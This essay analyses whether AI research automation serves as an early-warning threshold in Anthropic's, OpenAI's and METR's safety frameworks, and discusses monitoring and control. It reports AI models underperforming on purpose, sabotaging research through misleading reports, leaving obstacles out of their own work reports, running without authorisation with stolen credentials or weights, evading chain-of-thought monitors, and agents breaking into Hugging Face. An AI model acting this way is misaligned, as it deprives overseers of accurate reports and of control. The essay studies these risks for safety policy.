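In one simulation, danger rises by one unit per period to a maximum of ten, and the threshold is five. Evaluators with sensitive tests take half a period on average to notice that danger has crossed the threshold. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they take about one and a half periods, and there is a just under 10 per cent chance that they never notice.

Results get much worse if good tests run out soon after the threshold. When sensitivity drops sharply at level six, evaluators with the weaker tests miss the crossing altogether 40 per cent of the time. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, the chance of missing it rises above 80 per cent. AI research may be in this position, since the Georgetown workshop found no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or setting the direction of research.

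Evaluators who concentrate on the hardest tests can lose track of how fast danger is rising below the threshold and be surprised when it is crossed. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current level with tests well beyond it. They also note that tests may fail in practice because competition leaves little time for testing, an AI system may underperform on purpose, or a company with a deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false alarm. Their numbers are illustrative, and real dangers don't lie on one scale, but their model shows that a threshold's usefulness depends on the tests around it.

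Delays in detecting and confirming a result use up a larger share of the warning as progress speeds up. Suppose tests typically notice the research threshold two points late, and confirming the result takes another 12 weeks, about the time between METR's arrival at Anthropic and the publication of its findings. With a gap of 10 points and a pace of 15 points a year, the eight-month lead leaves about three and a half months for action. At 1.9 times the pace, the 4.2-month lead leaves about two and a half weeks. A company that tested its own models continuously could save most of the 12 weeks, since it wouldn't have to negotiate access or wait for a published report. It would also have to decide in advance which results would make it act, because two and a half weeks leaves very little time to debate whether the warning is real.

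## How do developers' safety frameworks use research automation as a signal?

OpenAI and Anthropic treat research automation mainly as a danger in itself. Both test separately for weapons uplift, so they can guard against it before a model reaches a research threshold. Anthropic once gave early warning as a reason for having a research threshold, but it meant warning of automated research in other fields.

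### From self-replication to AI research

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, treated a model's ability to survive autonomously as a warning sign. The test was a set of tasks that resembled steps towards self-replication and would take an expert about two to eight hours. If a model succeeded at half of them, Anthropic would have to adopt its next level of safeguards, ASL-3.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically. The same revision added a threshold for AI research. Anthropic reasoned that systems that could significantly advance AI development might speed up progress beyond the company's ability to find and deal with new risks, and might also be an early sign that AI could soon automate research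 in other fields. Karnofsky published much the same argument two months later.

Critics argued that Anthropic had weakened a commitment by replacing an earlier warning with a later one. In their view, a model that can copy itself is already worrying, while one that can automate AI research could be catastrophic. They also objected to the loss of a fixed pass mark. Under the new policy, Anthropic's staff would argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and its executives would decide whether they agreed.

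Anthropic explained both changes. It had chosen self-replication in 2023 to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer believed that replication at that level called for ASL-3 safeguards. On the pass mark, it said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

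Later evidence supports Anthropic on self-replication. In 2025 the best model scored above 50 per cent on most of RepliBench's evaluations, yet AISI thought that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. A score of 50 per cent on the separate steps was therefore a poor sign that a model could replicate. The critics' complaint about vagueness has held up better. Anthropic has revised its research threshold several times since 2024, and in October 2026 outsiders couldn't tell whether its models had crossed it. But the old pass mark was also less firm than it looked, because the 2023 policy called its tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change.

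### Anthropic's reasons in 2026

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic no longer lists early warning among its reasons for testing AI research before research in energy, robotics or weapons. The three reasons it gives are that AI research probably suits what AI systems are already good at, that it is easier to assess, and that it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats in the policy "develop very quickly".

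The first reason partly supports the old claim, because a field that suits AI's current strengths is likely to be automated early. The second, ease of assessment, is a practical reason to start there and doesn't show which ability comes first. According to the third, research automation is a cause of the other dangers, so a developer that believes this should expect a short warning.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't depend on research skill to detect those dangers. However, version 3.4 of its framework has no threshold for hacking and no longer has a checkpoint for self-replication. The closest substitute is its threshold for sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily. In its May 2025 revision, Anthropic had already described AI systems sabotaging the company from inside as the main threat at its lower threshold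 for research automation, and wrote that this generally didn't depend on anyone stealing a model.

### What the research threshold sets off at Anthropic

At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that any leading developer make a strong argument for each of three claims:

1. Nobody outside the company, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing them.
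2. Its models don't significantly help malicious insiders to cause one either, even those with the most access. The controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive.
3. The developer has not trained its models to have dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or the models are for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

The first claim would probably require security that can withstand ordinary operations by the world's best state hackers. The third requires an alignment case or a substitute for one, such as evidence that monitoring and limits on access would stop a model with bad goals. Anthropic wants a very high standard of evidence here. By this stage AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and they might be good enough at deception to tamper with it.

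These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. Its plans at this threshold include carrying out ambitious security projects, logging all critical AI development work, using AI systems to search those logs for signs of trouble, and regularly assessing how its models behave. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public but not as hard commitments. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but for research automation it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

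Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026 because total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is reasonable for a single company, but every company can make it, and if they all do, models could cross the research threshold without anyone slowing down. To address this, Anthropic proposes that outside bodies, probably backed by national regulation, decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

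Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both of which require that it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold. In the first, there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Anthropic will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

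Neither promise seems likely to have much effect soon. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on thezvi, that Epoch's index put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly level in November 2026. Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that OpenAI was far behind. No outside body had confirmed that all of Anthropic's rivals could make a strong argument for safety, either.

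Outside review is the most certain consequence of crossing the threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, and then removes so much from the public risk report that readers can't judge its conclusions, it must give the full report to at least one independent reviewer. The reviewer then publishes an assessment, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. This would address a problem with existing evidence, since readers of METR's November study had to take its central judgement on trust. The review can inform the public about a danger, but it doesn't require the company to act.

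These rules give the research threshold more influence than its place in a list of four suggests. If a model could design novel biological weapons but could not yet automate research, Anthropic would apply the protections it plans for novel weapons, but the two promises to delay and the automatic requirement for outside review would not apply. Anthropic's strongest measures therefore still depend on research automation arriving no later than the other dangers.

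### What OpenAI did when a model reached High

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to guide how it recognises new capabilities and plans its response to them. The framework covers self-improvement, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI rates each danger separately, so it could treat a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported, long before it released a model rated High in self-improvement. The framework therefore treats research automation as a danger in itself and doesn't rely on it as a warning of the others.

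GPT-6.2 Astra is the first test of what OpenAI does when a model's research skill reaches High. According to passages that thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and evaluation. It also limited access to versions of Astra that refuse fewer requests. At launch, only a small, separately approved group was due to get the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

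OpenAI also described how a model doing research could cause harm. It could commit the kind of sabotage discussed earlier, such as giving misleading accounts of experiments, which could pass for ordinary work and then weaken the safety measures for future models. Research agents might also get hold of passwords or model weights and run without authorisation. Both dangers come from the research itself, and neither requires a novice with a laboratory or large numbers of robots.

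It is unclear how much of OpenAI's response came from the research rating. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to both GPT-6.2 models, although Sol was rated below High in self-improvement. Both models were rated Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier, so the company had other good reasons to improve monitoring and containment. A company could also apply all the protections in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the system card, without a research threshold. The document organises them by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model, and protection against misuse after release.

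The system card also gives reasons to doubt the monitoring. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High, but doesn't expect its precautions to be enough when they are most needed. He thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. If that is right, OpenAI has some protection now, but its main response to better research agents depends on monitoring, which these agents are getting better at evading.

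OpenAI did start preparing early for one other danger, models that reach the Critical level in biology. It is developing four scenarios to help plan safeguards for such models, though neither GPT-6.2 model has reached that level.

### Would an alignment case at the research threshold come too late?

If developers wait until a model reaches the research threshold to require an alignment case, it will probably be too late, because AI systems can damage the evidence before they cross it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an early example of this risk. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below High in self-improvement. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice Sol lying, but weren't confident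 that they would have. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thought that this would probably change.

Anthropic partly avoids this problem by recommending a related argument earlier, once it is plausible that AI systems could carry out disastrous sabotage. Developers should then make a strong case that the systems won't do so. At first this case can be simple and rest mostly on what the models can't do. As the models improve, developers need more evidence from monitoring and limits on access, and more evidence about the models' dispositions. Starting early lets a developer check its methods for judging disposition while its models are still too weak to do much harm if the methods fail.

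But the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm stops working just when models become useful for research. Developers then need evidence that the model is not disposed to cause harm, and models that can tell when they are being tested make this kind of evidence the least reliable. A developer might spend two years on a safety case based on this evidence and still not have a convincing one. The time needed to prepare, m, could then exceed any warning time that a research threshold gives.

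METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that developers can adapt, restricts internal use of a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research. Before staff can use the model, the developer must publish a plan for ensuring that alignment methods keep up with capabilities, and make a safety case that the model won't sabotage safety research or start unauthorised copies of itself. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do these things, that controls would prevent them, or that the model is aligned. An outside party must also approve an argument for each major increase in scale before training begins.

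Anthropic sets a later deadline for telling the public. If it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from research automation or misalignment than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It may well do the analysis sooner, but if it took the full 30 days, a model with as much access as the hypothetical System B could get about one hidden flaw past the company's checks.

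The wording of Anthropic's threshold helps a little because it covers a doubling of progress that the company expects as well as one it observes. A company that acted on a forecast could begin its alignment case before the acceleration showed up in the data. METR's estimate compared a year of progress with earlier years, so by the time METR published it, Anthropic's models had already been improving at about double the old rate for many months.

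### Three ways to set the alarm

On the record so far, a framework that used one research threshold to trigger safeguards against every danger would have triggered them too late. If the threshold had been OpenAI's High level, the safeguards would have come after the company's ratings for known biological weapons and for hacking, and after AI agents had broken into real organisations. The advantage of a single threshold is simplicity, since research tests are quick and everyone would know which result mattered.

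Separate tests for each danger avoid these failures, provided the tests work, but they don't necessarily waste fewer resources on false alarms. Suppose there are four dangers, guarding against each takes one unit of resources, and every test has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. A false alarm from a single research trigger wastes all four units, or 0.4 on average. Four separate tests also waste 0.4 on average. They produce false alarms more often, with a 34 per cent chance of at least one if their errors are independent (1 − 0.9⁴), but each wastes only one unit. The main advantage of separate tests is that they measure each danger directly.

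Their weakness is that a test for a danger may give no time to prepare for it. If the test detects only the finished ability, L is zero at best. For some dangers, good tests such as laboratory trials with novices are also slow and expensive, so a developer may learn of the danger only after it has arrived.

Earlier triggers are meant to recover that time. They could be based on partial automation of research, as Davidson's warning signs are, or on smaller abilities that a dangerous one requires. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, proposes the second approach in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025). It defines precursors as "but for" skills, without which a model couldn't perform the dangerous action. It would arrange them on a scale from basic abilities to unacceptable risk and use them as finer triggers in companies' safety policies. Developers would report each precursor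 to government bodies such as AISI as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and these bodies would alert one another.

If a danger really requires a certain skill, the danger can't appear before the skill does. No correlation between test scores gives as strong a guarantee. But it is hard to prove that a skill is necessary. For example, an agent seeking to survive might seem to need a stolen copy of a model, when it could pay for access to one instead. Skill at AI research is not a precursor of weapons uplift in Apollo's sense, because a model can advise a novice on weapons without that skill.

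Precursors also cause false alarms, since models can have most of the skills that a danger requires and lack the last one for years. An alarm based on the ability to rent computers, which models already had in 2025, would have gone off long before any agent could survive on its own.

| Design | Missed warnings | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One research trigger for all dangers | Many so far: known biological weapons, hacking and unauthorised action all came before High | Each one sets off every safeguard | Cheap to test, expensive when wrong |
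| Separate tests for each danger | Few if the tests are good, but little time to prepare | More frequent, each limited to one danger | Several sets of tests, including slow laboratory trials |
| Earlier triggers | Fewest, if the chosen skills really do come first | Most | Low if the first response is cheap |

When false alarms are frequent, the first response should cost little compared with the damage it is meant to prevent. In the earlier formula for costly precautions, if a precaution costs a tenth of the damage, each extra point of false alarms must raise the share of crises caught by 2.25 points. If it costs a hundredth, the required gain falls to about 0.18 points. More testing and early work on safeguards cost little enough to start on weak evidence, but a long pause in development does not.

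METR's template combines early triggers with separate tests in this way. It starts with inexpensive benchmarks in weapons, hacking and AI research, with pass marks well below the scores of human experts. On one set of multiple-choice questions about biology procedures, for example, experts scored 79 per cent and GPT-4o 57.4 per cent, so the pass mark would be lower still. If a model passes in any of the three areas, or reaches a general capability threshold, the developer must test thoroughly for each danger. Only those later tests can trigger the expensive safeguards.

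METR wrote the template for companies behind the leaders and warns that its later stages may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. The template leaves the pass marks blank, but developers are meant to set them below what the best models of early 2024 scored, so a leading company's models would exceed them immediately. Such a company could still use the same two stages with harder tests. For each danger, it could also publish two scores that METR suggests: one below which it is confident that a model isn't dangerous, and one it would expect from a dangerous model. The gap between them would show how much warning the company was relying on, and outsiders could check how quickly its models were moving from the first score towards the second.

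Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint worked similarly, since reaching it would have prompted more testing and preparation but not the full safeguards. After dropping the checkpoint, Anthropic had no early trigger for autonomous survival, a danger for which one would be especially useful. Version 3.4 of its framework also lacks a lower research threshold that could trigger lighter precautions.

For weapons and hacking, the best early triggers are probably easier tests of the same danger. OpenAI executives expected a High rating in biology about a month before the company gave one. OpenAI also said it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, and less than four weeks later it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had it. Those warnings left too little time to build new safeguards from scratch, but they came before the biology and hacking ratings, whereas the research rating came after both.
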